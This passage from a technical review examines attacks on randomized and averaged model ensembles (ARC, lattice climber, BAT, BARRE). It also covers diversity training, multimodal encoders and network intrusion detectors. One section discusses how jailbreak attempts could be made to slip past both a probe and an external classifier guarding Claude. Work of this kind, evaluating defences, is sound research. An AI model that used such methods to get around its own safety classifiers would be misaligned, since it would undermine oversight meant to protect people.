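The last two rows use the order that Gnecco Heredia and colleagues recommend, from the heaviest member to the lightest. This order always gives the optimal result with two linear members, but it can fail with more. It fails in the last row, where member 4 is the heaviest but members 1, 2 and 3 together weigh more than members 3 and 4.

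An evaluator can reduce this risk by repeating the attack with different orders and keeping the best result. In the example with equal weights, the attack ends at {3, 4} only if member 4 comes before members 1 and 2, which happens in a third of all orders. Three random orders all miss the optimal set about 4% of the time. Larger ensembles can have many more maximal sets, so a few random orders may not be enough.

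For neural networks, PGD may fail to find a shared perturbation even if one exists, so the lattice climber keeps a new perturbation whenever the members it fools have more total weight than those fooled by the old one. It then resets the pool to the members that the new perturbation fools. The attack is slower than ARC on linear members because it runs a full PGD search for each member, with 100 or 200 steps in the tests below, while ARC computes one gradient per member.

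Gnecco Heredia and colleagues first compared the attacks on two linear members whose boundaries were equally far from the input. They increased the angle between the directions to the two boundaries, which shrinks the region where one perturbation fools both members. ARC began fooling only one member while this region still existed, whereas the lattice climber fooled both until the region disappeared. For example, if the boundaries are at 0.6ε, ARC's formula gives a shared perturbation up to an angle of about 87 degrees, but one exists up to about 106 degrees.

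The second test used random linear members in 256 dimensions, with an ℓ2 budget of 1 and nearly equal weights. The boundaries had uniformly random directions, and their offsets from the input were normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. Over 500 random ensembles of each size, the lattice climber fooled members with more total weight on average than ARC did, and its lead grew with the number of members.

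The lattice climber's lead over ARC depended on the distances from the input to the members' boundaries. When all the boundaries were about 0.2 away, the lattice climber always fooled every member, while ARC did worse as the ensemble grew. A perturbation that fools every member should exist in this case, because random directions in 256 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and M perpendicular boundaries at distance 0.2 meet at distance 0.2√M, which is within the budget for up to 25 members. When the distances varied more, the lattice climber also fooled a smaller share of the members as the ensemble grew, but it still did better than ARC. It also beat ARC on trained image classifiers.

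### Choosing a label for every model

Some attackers may want each model to make a specific error. Megyeri, Hegedűs and Jelasity (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Model Sets*, study an attacker who chooses a wrong label for each model in a list and looks for the smallest perturbation that produces exactly those labels. If the attacker picks the same label for all of them, the perturbation also defeats an ensemble that requires unanimity. An attacker who works for one manufacturer could instead choose a different error for each competing product.

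For each model, the target label must score at least as high as every other label. As in DeepFool, an earlier attack on single networks, Megyeri and colleagues replace these conditions with linear approximations around the current point, take a step of limited size towards satisfying them, and repeat. They tried three ways to choose the step:

- Move straight towards the target of the model that is farthest from its own.
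- Average the directions for all the models, giving more weight to those that are farther from their targets.
- Aim for the point where every model is exactly on the boundary of its target label, using a matrix pseudo-inverse.

The attack was tested on three small networks for mobile devices, three networks from the DenseNet family, and all six together. The models sorted ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The target labels were random, the same for every model, or deliberately difficult, such as labels to which all the models gave low probability. Every attack succeeded, on 52 to 74 images per group. One perturbed photograph of a Gila monster made the six networks output bison, balloon, pole, acorn, washbasin and custard apple.

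Adding models made the attack slightly harder. When all the models only had to output the same wrong label, the first method needed an average of 7 to 9 steps for one model, about 26 for three and about 58 for six. Even for six models, the perturbations changed each pixel value by less than 1% of its range on average. Megyeri and colleagues minimized the size of the perturbation instead of fixing a budget, so μmax was 1 at each of these images for any ℓ2 budget at least as large as the perturbation they found. None of these networks had been trained to resist attacks.

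### When the members are hidden

All of these attacks use the members' gradients. An attacker who can't see the members can collect or train substitute models, find a perturbation that raises their average loss, and hope that it transfers to the members. Averaging makes more sense here than in a white-box attack, because the average over the substitutes is an estimate of the loss on a model the attacker has never seen.

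Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, develop a theory of this estimate. They treat the substitutes and the hidden model as draws from one distribution of trained models. The transferability error of a perturbed input is the difference between the highest expected loss that any allowed perturbation could cause on a model from this distribution and the expected loss that this one causes. For squared loss, they prove that

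transferability error = highest expected loss − (f̄(x′) − y)² − Var f(x′)

where f̄(x′) is the average output over the distribution. They call the squared term vulnerability and the variance diversity, and advise attackers to pick substitutes that are both strong and diverse.

However, the theorem is about loss, and a higher loss can go with fewer fooled models. Suppose the true label is +1 and each model predicts the sign of its output. If every model outputs −1, the vulnerability term is 4, the variance is 0, and all the models are wrong. If half output −3 and half output +1, the vulnerability term is still 4 but the variance is also 4, so the expected loss doubles even though only half the models are wrong.

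Yao and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the transferability error. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of substitutes, and is larger when the substitutes depend more on one another. If nothing else changes, halving the bound takes four times as many substitutes. The main version of the theorem assumes that the hidden model comes from the same distribution as the substitutes, which an attacker may be unable to check. Yao and colleagues describe an extension to different distributions.

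They tested the theory with 54 small networks, combining six architectures, three ways of transforming the training images and three strengths of regularization. The target was a separately trained ResNet-18. Attacks that used more substitutes, up to 18 at a time, succeeded more often on all three image data sets. But the variance was only about a tenth as large as the loss as the attack progressed. When they varied the number of substitutes on CIFAR-10, the variance was about a hundredth of the vulnerability term. Nearly all of the effect in the decomposition therefore came from how strongly the perturbation fooled the substitutes on average.

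Diversity could still help by making the substitutes a better sample of the models the attacker might face. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, reports that perturbations tend to transfer better when the attack takes into account both the diversity of the substitutes and the shape of the loss around the perturbed input. It also finds that weighting all substitutes equally is not the best choice.

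### How far a measured share can fall short

Perdomo and Singer's experiment with linear digit classifiers shows how far a measured share can fall below μmax, because the exact search gives the true value for these classifiers. They trained five classifiers to distinguish the digits 0, 1 and 2, each on images with a different random 75% of the pixels set to zero, and attacked 100 test images that all five classified correctly. The table gives the average share of the five classifiers that one perturbation fooled within an ℓ2 budget of 1.3.

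| Attack | Share of members fooled | Implied robust accuracy of a random draw |
|---|---|---|
| Best attack on a single member | 20% | 80% |
| Attack on the averaged model | 69% | 31% |
| Exact search | 88% | 12% |

The best attack on a single member fooled only that member, because the classifiers relied on mostly different pixels. A classifier drawn at random from the ensemble was right 12% of the time under attack, but an evaluator who tried only attacks on single members would have put the figure at 80%.

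Perdomo and Singer could not exactly compute the perturbation that fools the most members of an ensemble of five ImageNet networks. Attacks on a single network fooled 30% of the members on average, attacks on the averaged model fooled 74%, and PGD on the reverse hinge losses fooled 84%. The largest share that can be fooled is therefore at least 84%, but the experiment gives no upper bound.

Every successful perturbation is valid evidence, so an evaluator can run several attacks and keep the most damaging result for each input. This matters most when comparing defences. Dbouk and Shanbhag warn that some training methods push the members' gradients in different directions, which is when adaptive PGD fails. Such training can raise the measured robust accuracy of a random draw even if μmax stays the same. When Dbouk and Shanbhag used ARC to re-test ensembles trained with BAT, the reported advantage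 over a single adversarially trained network disappeared.

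## Do members trained or built to differ still fail together?

Networks that start from different random weights end up with different parameters, even when trained on the same images. This difference protects an ensemble only if the members' vulnerability regions are also separate. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues tested this on sets of 3, 5, 8 and 12 image classifiers trained independently on unaltered images. They attacked randomized ensembles of these classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with a budget of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and, in a separate test, 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm.

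The lattice climber attack builds a group of members that a single perturbation fools, adding one member at a time. Under the ℓ∞ budget, it reduced the accuracy of every ensemble to 0.0% on both data sets. A randomized ensemble scores zero on an image only if one perturbation fools all its members, so even in the ensembles of twelve, all the members failed together on practically every image. Under the ℓ2 budget, the attack reduced accuracy to at most 0.2%.

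These figures also limit the matching penny gap. The average gap equals the members' average risk minus the mixture's risk. No member's risk can exceed 100%, so the mixture's accuracy under any attack is an upper limit on the average gap. For independently trained members the limit is 0.2 percentage points, so choosing among them at random barely helps at these budgets.

### How training can make members differ

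Ordinary training lowers each member's loss without accounting for the weaknesses members share. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers proposed several ways to account for them. Deng and Mu (2023) review these in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* before adding their own.

ADP (adaptive diversity promoting) compares the members' scores for the wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, each member gives an image nine such scores, which ADP treats as an arrow in nine dimensions. It rewards members whose arrows span a large volume, which happens when the arrows are perpendicular. Because scores cannot be negative, members with perpendicular arrows favour different wrong labels. For example, one might give its leftover probability to "dog" and another to "ship". ADP also uses Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to discourage overconfident predictions.

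ADP therefore discourages members from agreeing on the same wrong label. This can help an ensemble that votes or averages, because wrong scores for different labels partly cancel. It does less for a randomized ensemble, where every wrong label counts as an error. With only two labels, members that are wrong always agree, because there is only one wrong label.

If the gradients of two members' losses with respect to the input are similar, the same small change to the input raises both losses. The gradient alignment loss (GAL) therefore penalizes the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones.

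Geometry limits how far this can go. Scale the gradients of M members to length 1, and let c be the average cosine over all pairs. The squared length of their sum is M + M(M − 1)c, which cannot be negative, so

c ≥ −1/(M − 1)

Two gradients can point in opposite directions, but three can all be at most 120 degrees apart, as in the earlier example where one perturbation could fool any two members but not all three. For eight members the maximum is about 98 degrees, barely more than perpendicular.

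The protection this gives depends on how close the boundaries are to the input. Suppose eight linear members each have a boundary at ℓ2 distance d from the input. If the directions to the boundaries are perpendicular, a perturbation of size 2.83d fools all eight. In the best arrangement, where the directions are 98 degrees apart, no perturbation fools all eight, but one of size 7d fools seven. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can therefore fool all eight perpendicular members if d is below 0.18, and seven members in the best arrangement if d is below 0.07.

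TRS (transferability reduced smooth) penalizes large gradients as well as similarity between members' gradients. If the loss surface bends sharply, two members' gradients can point in different directions at an image but in similar directions a short distance away. Smaller gradients also make each member harder to fool. A linear member's distance to its boundary is its score divided by the length of the score's gradient, so halving that length at the same score doubles the distance. A later method, CLDL, measures diversity by both predictions and gradients.

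DVERGE trains each member to resist perturbations that exploit the others. It perturbs a training image so that one member's internal features resemble those of an image from a different class, then trains the other members to give the perturbed image its original label. This targets the transfer of attacks between members more directly than a gradient penalty does. But each training perturbation exploits only one member, and an attacker can search for one that fools several at once.

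Deng and Mu observe that diversity can leave some members weak on certain inputs, and that the ensemble then fails if the others are not strong enough to correct them. To address this, their method, iGAT (interactive global adversarial training), creates adversarial examples against the whole ensemble and uses a probabilistic rule to distribute the hardest ones among the members for training. It also adds a loss term that targets the members' most severe weaknesses. Deng and Mu applied iGAT to four existing ensemble defences and report improvements of up to 17% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

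They also prove that averaging two networks' scores, or taking the maximum, gives a lower expected error than using one network. The theorem covers pairs of similar inputs from different classes and assumes, among other things, that the loss surface does not bend too sharply. It gives no limit on the share of members that one perturbation can fool.

### Shared attacks on GAL and DVERGE ensembles

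Gnecco Heredia and colleagues tested two of these methods, GAL and DVERGE, with ensembles of three, five and eight members. They compared three attacks, each with 100 gradient steps: adaptive PGD, which follows the members' average loss and was run with five random restarts; ARC, which handles the members one at a time; and the lattice climber. The table gives the accuracy of DVERGE ensembles on CIFAR-10 under each attack.

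| Budget | Members | Adaptive PGD | ARC | Lattice climber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 3 | 33.3% | 14.4% | 0.1% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 5 | 31.3% | 26.3% | 0.6% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 8 | 25.2% | 33.6% | 2.6% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 3 | 47.4% | 16.2% | 9.0% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 5 | 51.4% | 26.9% | 17.2% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 8 | 51.4% | 38.2% | 29.0% |

Under the ℓ∞ budget, accuracy falls as members are added under adaptive PGD but more than doubles under ARC, so the two attacks would lead an evaluator to opposite conclusions about adding members. Both attacks missed much of the damage, leaving accuracy between 14.4% and 33.6%, while the lattice climber left at most 2.6% at any ensemble size.

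ARC also did worse as the number of independently trained members grew. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was still 3.7% after ARC attacked twelve of them under the ℓ∞ budget, although the lattice climber fooled all twelve on nearly every image. Measured accuracy can therefore rise as members are added only because the attack becomes less effective.

Subtracting the accuracy from 100% gives the average share of the ensemble, by weight, that is wrong. The next table shows this share for ensembles of eight, both under the lattice climber and without an attack.

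| Data set | Training | Unaltered images | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Independent | 8.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | GAL | 16.1% | 93.6% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | DVERGE | 11.3% | 71.0% | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Independent | 35.2% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | GAL | 52.4% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | DVERGE | 38.9% | 89.0% | 98.4% |

If the eight DVERGE members have equal weight, an average of 0.9 members misclassify each unaltered CIFAR-10 image. Under attack, the average rises to 5.7 with the ℓ2 budget and 7.8 with the ℓ∞ budget, so the attack adds 4.8 and 6.9 errors per image.

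Ordinary mistakes account for much more of the total on CIFAR-100. The average image has 3.1 members wrong before the attack and 7.1 after it under the ℓ2 budget. This increase of 4.0 is smaller than the increase on CIFAR-10 only because fewer members were right to begin with. The attack removes 82% of the correct weight on CIFAR-100 and 67% on CIFAR-10.

GAL provided little protection and reduced accuracy substantially. It roughly doubled the error rate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, and on CIFAR-100 more than half of its members' predictions were wrong even without an attack. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues had already changed GAL's default settings because those settings produced models that were not accurate enough after 200 passes through the training data.

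DVERGE did help under the ℓ2 budget, leaving 29.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.0% for independent training. It is unclear how much of this comes from diversity. If the attacker could fool every member separately on every image, the whole 29 percentage points would be the matching penny gap. If each member alone had a risk of 71%, the gap would be zero, and DVERGE would only have made the members stronger. Telling which explanation is right requires attacking each member alone, but the published results cover only the mixtures.

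The true accuracy may also be lower than 29.0%, because a shared perturbation is harder to find when the regions barely overlap. Some of the rise from 9.0% with three members to 29.0% with eight could therefore come from searches that missed a perturbation that exists.

### Is the ℓ∞ budget too large for these members?

An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is standard for adversarially trained networks. Members without this training are so weak against perturbations of this size that the test is a poor measure of diversity. Such a perturbation can have an ℓ2 norm about 3.5 times the ℓ2 budget in these experiments.

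The ℓ∞ norm can also cancel the benefit of different gradients. Suppose one member uses only the left half of an image and another uses only the right half. Their gradients are perpendicular because no pixel affects both. An ℓ∞ limit applies to each pixel separately, so an attacker can change every pixel in both halves by the maximum amount and fool both members if each can be fooled alone. An ℓ2 limit applies to the whole image, so larger changes to one half leave less room for changes to the other.

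Under any norm, the matching penny gap depends on the size of the attacker's budget. The gap is zero when the budget is zero, because the attacker can only submit the original image, and zero again when the budget is large enough for one perturbation to fool every member. Diversity can only show up at budgets between these extremes, where the attacker can reach several vulnerability regions but not a point that they all share. For the perpendicular linear members described above, these budgets lie between d and 2.83d. A good test of diversity would attack the members separately and together at a series of budgets and plot the gap.

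DVERGE's training does include some perturbed images. For the CIFAR-100 ensembles, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues set its perturbation size to 0.07 for three and five members and 0.05 for eight, both above 8/255 (0.031). But these perturbations are based on other members' weaknesses, whereas adversarial training uses the most damaging perturbation it can find for the member being trained.

A perturbation size of 8/255 is still a fair test of security, because an attacker has no reason to choose a size that suits the defence. Other classifiers also do much better at that size. Choosing at random among Dbouk and Shanbhag's five adversarially trained copies of one network gave an error rate of 54.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.4% for the eight DVERGE members.

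Those figures come from different attacks, but a stronger shared attack could not eliminate the difference between them. Each copy alone had an error rate of about 58%, and if that figure is accurate, drawing one at random cannot produce a higher rate. Nearly all of the copies' advantage therefore came from the strength of each member. That strength came with more errors on unaltered images, which the copies misclassified about 26% of the time, compared with 11.3% for the DVERGE members.

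### One strong member and one weak one

An ensemble can also combine parts that differ far more than two image classifiers trained on the same data. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) studies language models that accept images. A vision encoder turns the image into numbers the language model can process, and some systems use two encoders. Malik and colleagues combined CLIP, a widely used encoder without adversarial training, with encoders adversarially trained on very large image collections.

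The table gives results for captioning photographs from the COCO data set. The CIDEr score measures how closely a caption matches captions that people wrote. Higher is better, and scores can exceed 100. AdvXL-G and AdvXL-H are two of the adversarially trained encoders.

| Encoders | Unaltered images | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 126.5 | 12.4 | 8.4 |
| AdvXL-G | 110.4 | 93.2 | 75.6 |
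| AdvXL-G and CLIP | 125.9 | 18.1 | 10.9 |
| AdvXL-H | 108.4 | 93.8 | 72.7 |
| AdvXL-G and AdvXL-H | 108.9 | 94.4 | 77.1 |

Adding CLIP to AdvXL-G raised the score on unaltered images almost to CLIP's level, but under attack the pair was nearly as weak as CLIP alone. Malik and colleagues conclude that the least robust encoder limits the robustness of the combination. Their results support a slightly weaker claim, since the mixed pair did a little better than CLIP, and the two robust encoders together did a little better than either one alone.

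The two encoders in the mixed pair shared few weaknesses. In a separate test, Malik and colleagues perturbed images by up to 8/255 to attack the CLIP system, and these images lowered the AdvXL-G system's score only from 110.4 to 109.8. The pair would therefore appear highly diverse in a transfer test, but it failed when the attack targeted both encoders together.

The likely reason is how the encoders are combined. A single language model takes the features from both encoders as input and produces one answer, instead of each encoder casting its own vote. An attacker who corrupts CLIP's features can therefore spoil the answer even if the other encoder's features remain sound. The language model may also have learned during training to rely on CLIP, which is more informative about unaltered images.

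Choosing at random between the two single-encoder systems would avoid this problem. If the scores in the table are the worst an attacker can cause, this mixture would average at least 42 at 8/255, halfway between the two systems' scores of 8.4 and 75.6, whereas the combined system scored 10.9. On unaltered images, the mixture would score about 118, below the combined system's 125.9.

### Varied detectors against transferred attacks

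Ensembles of intrusion detectors, which look for malicious activity in network traffic, can also combine entirely different types of model. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) trained fifteen detectors, including decision trees, linear models and neural networks, to label traffic records as normal or malicious. Alatawi then used eight attack algorithms to alter malicious records to fool one of the neural networks, and tested the same altered records on all the detectors.

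These records often fooled ensembles of the most accurate detectors too. A majority vote labelled 60% of them as normal, averaging the members' scores labelled 55%, and a model trained to combine the members' outputs labelled 52%. Single detectors averaged 56% in the detailed results, though the abstract gives 41%. The ensembles included the network that the attacks had targeted, but that network alone could not decide a vote. Each time the majority vote failed, the altered record had fooled at least half of the members.

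The attacks behind this average had very different success rates. PGD succeeded against the ensembles 98% of the time, while the two weakest attacks succeeded only 13% and 9%. An evaluator who had tried only those two would have concluded that varied members provide excellent protection.

Adversarial training made a much bigger difference. Training the detectors on altered records lowered the attacks' average success rate to 25%. An ensemble made only of LightGBM models, a type of decision-tree model, lowered it to 3% when trained on the same kinds of altered records. It did far better than the ensembles that mixed model types.

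The 3% is weaker evidence about an attacker who adapts. The altered records in training and testing came from the same eight algorithms and the same target network. A separate classifier could identify with 97% accuracy which of the eight had altered a record, so the algorithms leave recognizable traces. The ensemble may have learned to spot such traces, which a new attack might not leave. Alatawi tested only transferred records, so the results give lower limits on how many detectors one record can fool. The attacks also changed numerical summaries of the traffic, and an attacker might be unable to produce real network packets that match the altered summaries.

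### Different versions of the input

Another option is to vary the members' inputs. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, designed a detector for hate speech, rumours and extremist posts. It first asks a language model to reword each post several times without changing its meaning. Several base detectors then score the original and every rewording. With four rewordings and three detectors, for example, the system combines fifteen scores.

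An attacker who finds a misspelling or synonym that fools every detector controls only one of the five versions of the post. The rewordings may remove that misspelling or synonym, so most of the fifteen scores can be right even if μmax is 1 for the original text. This argument depends on the rewordings keeping the post's meaning and on the detectors usually being right about ordinary text. It is weaker if an attacker can find wording that still fools the detectors after the post is reworded.

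The weights also vary with the input, unlike those of a randomized ensemble. Chai and colleagues train a network to set the weight of each score, on the assumption that a detector is less reliable if its scores vary widely between versions of the same text. They train the detectors and the weighting network in turn on adversarial examples, using separate data for each. According to their abstract, the system was more accurate under attack on all three kinds of content. But an attacker with full access could try to change the text so that weight shifts towards the detectors it already fools.

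### A probe and a text classifier

Anthropic's safeguards for its Claude language models provide some of the best evidence that differently built members complement each other. These safeguards are meant to detect conversations in which a model gives harmful help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of classifier for this task. An external classifier is a separate language model that reads the conversation. A probe is a linear function of the protected model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text.

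Cunningham and colleagues tested one probe and two external classifiers, one about a third the size of the other, and combined them in pairs by averaging their logits. The test set held about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get around the safeguards. They set every system to flag 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations, so no system could do better simply by flagging more of them. The probe and the larger external classifier together let the fewest harmful responses through and did substantially better than either one alone. Pairing the two external classifiers brought only a modest gain.

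The members' predictions fit this result. Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly two classifiers order the same exchanges from least to most suspicious. It was lower between the probe and the larger external classifier than between the two external classifiers, even though all three were trained on similar data. Cunningham and colleagues chose each pair's weights on the test set, which slightly inflates the pairs' results, but equal weights worked almost as well for the best pair.

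This comparison does not measure μmax, because it used a fixed set of exchanges and nobody searched for a prompt that would get past both the probe and the external classifier. A low correlation on earlier attacks means those attacks rarely fooled both members, but an attacker who targets the pair needs only one prompt that does. The two vision encoders also looked complementary in a transfer test, but they failed once the attack targeted both.

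## Do ensembles designed for random selection hold up under attack?

Methods such as GAL and DVERGE train members to differ but don't specify how the system combines them. A few other methods train members specifically for a system that draws one at random for each prediction. One of these, boosted adversarial training (BAT), appeared to make a mixture of two networks far more robust than one adversarially trained network, but a re-test with ARC contradicted this result.

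### Boosted adversarial training

Pinot and colleagues based BAT on their theorem about mixing a classifier with the one that does best against the optimal attack on it. BAT approximates this pair with two neural networks:

1. Train the first member adversarially, with 20 steps of PGD per image and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.
2. Attack the finished first member on the training images, and save the perturbed images with their correct labels.
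3. Train the second member on these saved images in the ordinary way, without making any new perturbations.
4. Attack the mixture at a range of selection probabilities, and keep the probabilities that give the highest robust accuracy.

The second member learns to resist perturbations made for the first, so an attacker who fools the first should usually fail when the system draws the second.

In Pinot and colleagues' main results, the system draws the first member with probability 0.8. Dbouk and Shanbhag give BAT's probabilities as 0.9 and 0.1, close to what they got from the search in step 4 when they reproduced the method.

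On CIFAR-10, Pinot and colleagues reported an accuracy of 0.55 for the mixture under adaptive PGD, against 0.42 for a single adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 0.40 and 0.26. The comparison somewhat favored BAT, because the single network was the version most accurate on unaltered images, while the mixture's first member was the version most accurate under attack. That first member scored 0.46 by itself on CIFAR-10, so the mixture gained 9 percentage points over it, compared with 13 over the single network.

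Pinot and colleagues tested the mixture carefully. They ran the attack for 100 steps from three random starting points, found that 200 steps did no more damage, and confirmed that accuracy fell to zero as the budget grew. These checks can show that the attack reached a high average loss, but not that it fooled as many members as possible.

### The re-test with ARC

In 2022, Dbouk and Shanbhag trained BAT mixtures with five network architectures on CIFAR-10: ResNet-20, ResNet-18, MobileNetV1, VGG-16 and WideResNet-28-4. They used an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and, separately, an ℓ2 budget of 128/255. In all ten cases, robust accuracy was 4 to 20 percentage points lower under ARC, which attacks the members one at a time, than under adaptive PGD. The mixture also scored 3 to 7 points below the single adversarially trained network.

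The previous comparison attacked the mixture with ARC but the single network with PGD. ARC is slightly stronger than PGD against single networks too, so the next table uses ARC on both. It covers four data sets, including SVHN, which contains photos of house numbers. The networks are ResNet-18 for ImageNet and ResNet-20 for the other three.

| Data set | Budget | Mixture under adaptive PGD | Mixture under ARC | First member alone under ARC |
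|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 74.7% | 60.2% | 65.5% |
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66.0% | 52.0% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 69.2% | 55.4% | 61.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.1% | 40.7% | 42.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 41.9% | 28.9% | 31.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 33.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 128/255 | 49.6% | 42.1% | 46.0% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 35.9% | 19.5% | 21.0% |

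The mixture is less robust than its first member in seven of the eight rows, by 1 to 6 points. In the remaining row, SVHN with the ℓ∞ budget, it was measured as 3 points more robust, but that figure can't be right. The second member's robust accuracy there was 0% and the first's was at most 49%. By the two-member theorem, no mixture of two such classifiers can exceed 50%, so ARC must have missed some perturbations.

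Zhang and colleagues also broke BAT independently in the same year. Dbouk and Shanbhag report that the attack was a version of adaptive PGD that averages the members' softmax outputs before computing the loss. Averaging probably helps because a member that is already confidently wrong then has almost no influence on the next step.

### Why the second member didn't help

The second member had almost no robustness of its own. In all eight settings, ARC reduced its accuracy to 0% and PGD reduced it to at most 0.13%. It was trained on images with perturbations made for the first member but none made for itself, so in this respect it resembled an undefended network.

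A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the second member in Pinot and colleagues' mixture was also completely vulnerable. An attacker could fool the first member wherever possible, which is on at least 54% of images, and the second member on the rest. The probabilities of drawing them are 0.8 and 0.2, so the error rate is at least

0.8 × 0.54 + 0.2 × 0.46 = 0.524

The mixture's true accuracy would then be at most 0.476, below the reported 0.55. An evaluator could find this out without a special attack on mixtures by attacking each member separately and, for each image, keeping the more damaging of the two perturbations.

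In the reproduction, the second member also seems to have acted as a decoy, with its gradient pulling the attack away from the first. Adaptive PGD left the CIFAR-10 mixture with 61.1% accuracy under the ℓ∞ budget. If the system drew the first member 90% of the time, that member must have been right on at least 57% of the perturbed images, even if the second was right on all of them. But when PGD attacked the first member alone, it reduced that member's accuracy to 45.7%.

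This would explain why the search for the best probabilities settled near 0.9. At that setting the second member still diverts adaptive PGD, but fooling it gains the attacker little. If the system always draws the first member, the second can no longer divert the attack, and measured accuracy falls. Dbouk and Shanbhag also attacked the first member alone. When its probability was between 0.8 and 1, this did more damage than any attack on the average that they tried, which is further evidence for the explanation. Under ARC, the best policy was to always use the first member.

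Pinot and colleagues also describe a version of BAT with more than two members. Each new member trains on perturbations made against the existing mixture, which does not yet include that member, so this version has the same weakness.

### How BARRE trains its members

In 2023, Dbouk and Shanbhag proposed a replacement called BARRE, short for Boosting Algorithm for Robust Randomized Ensembles. The main change is that each new member takes part in the attack used to train it:

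1. Train the first member adversarially.
2. Start the next member as a copy of the previous one, add it to the ensemble, and give all members equal probability.
3. For each small batch of training images, use adaptive PGD to perturb the images against the whole ensemble, including the new member.
4. Adjust the new member's parameters so that it does better on these perturbed images, and leave the other members unchanged.
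5. Every ten passes through the training data, search again for the best selection probabilities. With two or three members, this only requires testing the short list of candidates.
6. After 100 passes, return to step 2 for the next member.

BAT was meant to make the two members vulnerable to different perturbations, but it left the second one vulnerable on almost every image. BARRE is meant to give the members different weaknesses while keeping each new member robust.

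Dbouk and Shanbhag trained BARRE with adaptive PGD even though they had shown that ARC is the stronger attack. In a test with two ResNet-20 networks, training with ARC made the mixture more accurate on unaltered images but much less robust on the test set. The mixture was much more robust on the training images, so the second network had apparently learned to resist perturbations of those particular images.

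### What BARRE adds to independent training

Dbouk and Shanbhag compared BARRE with two other randomized ensembles. One consists of networks trained adversarially and independently from different random starting weights. The other draws at random from networks trained with MRBoost, a method designed for ensembles that average scores. Each ensemble has either four ResNet-18s or five of the smaller networks. The table gives robust accuracy under ARC with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

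| Data set | Network | One network | Independent members | MRBoost members | BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 41.99% | 45.77% | 46.66% | 47.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV1 | 46.22% | 49.57% | 48.91% | 49.91% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 48.72% | 51.43% | 51.82% | 52.13% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-20 | 17.69% | 19.65% | 21.04% | 21.11% |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV1 | 23.45% | 25.74% | 25.95% | 27.53% |
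| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 24.15% | 26.73% | 25.65% | 26.93% |

BARRE has the highest figure in every row, but independent training accounts for most of its gain over a single network. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, independent training alone provides 2.71 of the 3.41 percentage points gained, or 79%. Across the six rows, this share ranges from 56% to 93%, and BARRE beats independent training by 0.2 to 1.8 points.

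BARRE's lead is so small because its members are individually weaker, which cancels most of the benefit of its larger matching penny gap. The four independent ResNet-18 networks have an average robust accuracy of 48.6% on CIFAR-10. Their mixture scores 2.8 points higher, and that difference is their measured gap. BARRE's measured gap is 6.1 points, but its members average only 46.0%. Each new member is weaker than the one before, from 48.7% for the first to 43.1% for the fourth.

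### Computing cost

The strongest argument for random selection is that it needs less computation. One prediction by a ResNet-18 network takes about 1.1 billion floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A BARRE ensemble of four such networks takes the same number because it runs only one of them for each prediction. A deterministic MRBoost ensemble, which averages all four, takes 4.4 billion. Their robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 are almost identical, at 52.13% for BARRE and 52.15% for MRBoost. On unaltered images, MRBoost is more accurate, at 85.1% compared with 83.5%.

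Random selection among small networks also compares well with using one larger network. On CIFAR-10, the five-member BARRE ensemble of MobileNetV1 networks is slightly more robust than a single ResNet-18 (49.9% against 48.7%) and uses less than a third of the computation per prediction.

These savings come from drawing only one member, so independently trained members take as little compute to run as BARRE's. Five independent MobileNetV1 networks also beat the single ResNet-18, with 49.6%. Neither approach saves memory, because the system has to store every member. BARRE's training takes more compute than independent training because each attack step needs gradients from all the members so far. Independent training needs only one member's gradient per step and can train all the members in parallel.

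### How secure is BARRE's lead?

These comparisons come from Dbouk and Shanbhag, who developed BARRE, and depend on ARC, which is known to miss perturbations. For the tests of BARRE, they improved ARC by making it go through the members in random order. The next table shows how the random order and the choice of attack affect the ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10 for two ensembles, each with four equally likely members.

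| Attack | Independent members | BARRE | BARRE's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive PGD on the average loss | 54.50% | 54.52% | 0.02 |
| Adaptive PGD on the average softmax outputs | 54.49% | 54.07% | −0.42 |
| ARC, fixed order | 52.42% | 53.62% | 1.20 |
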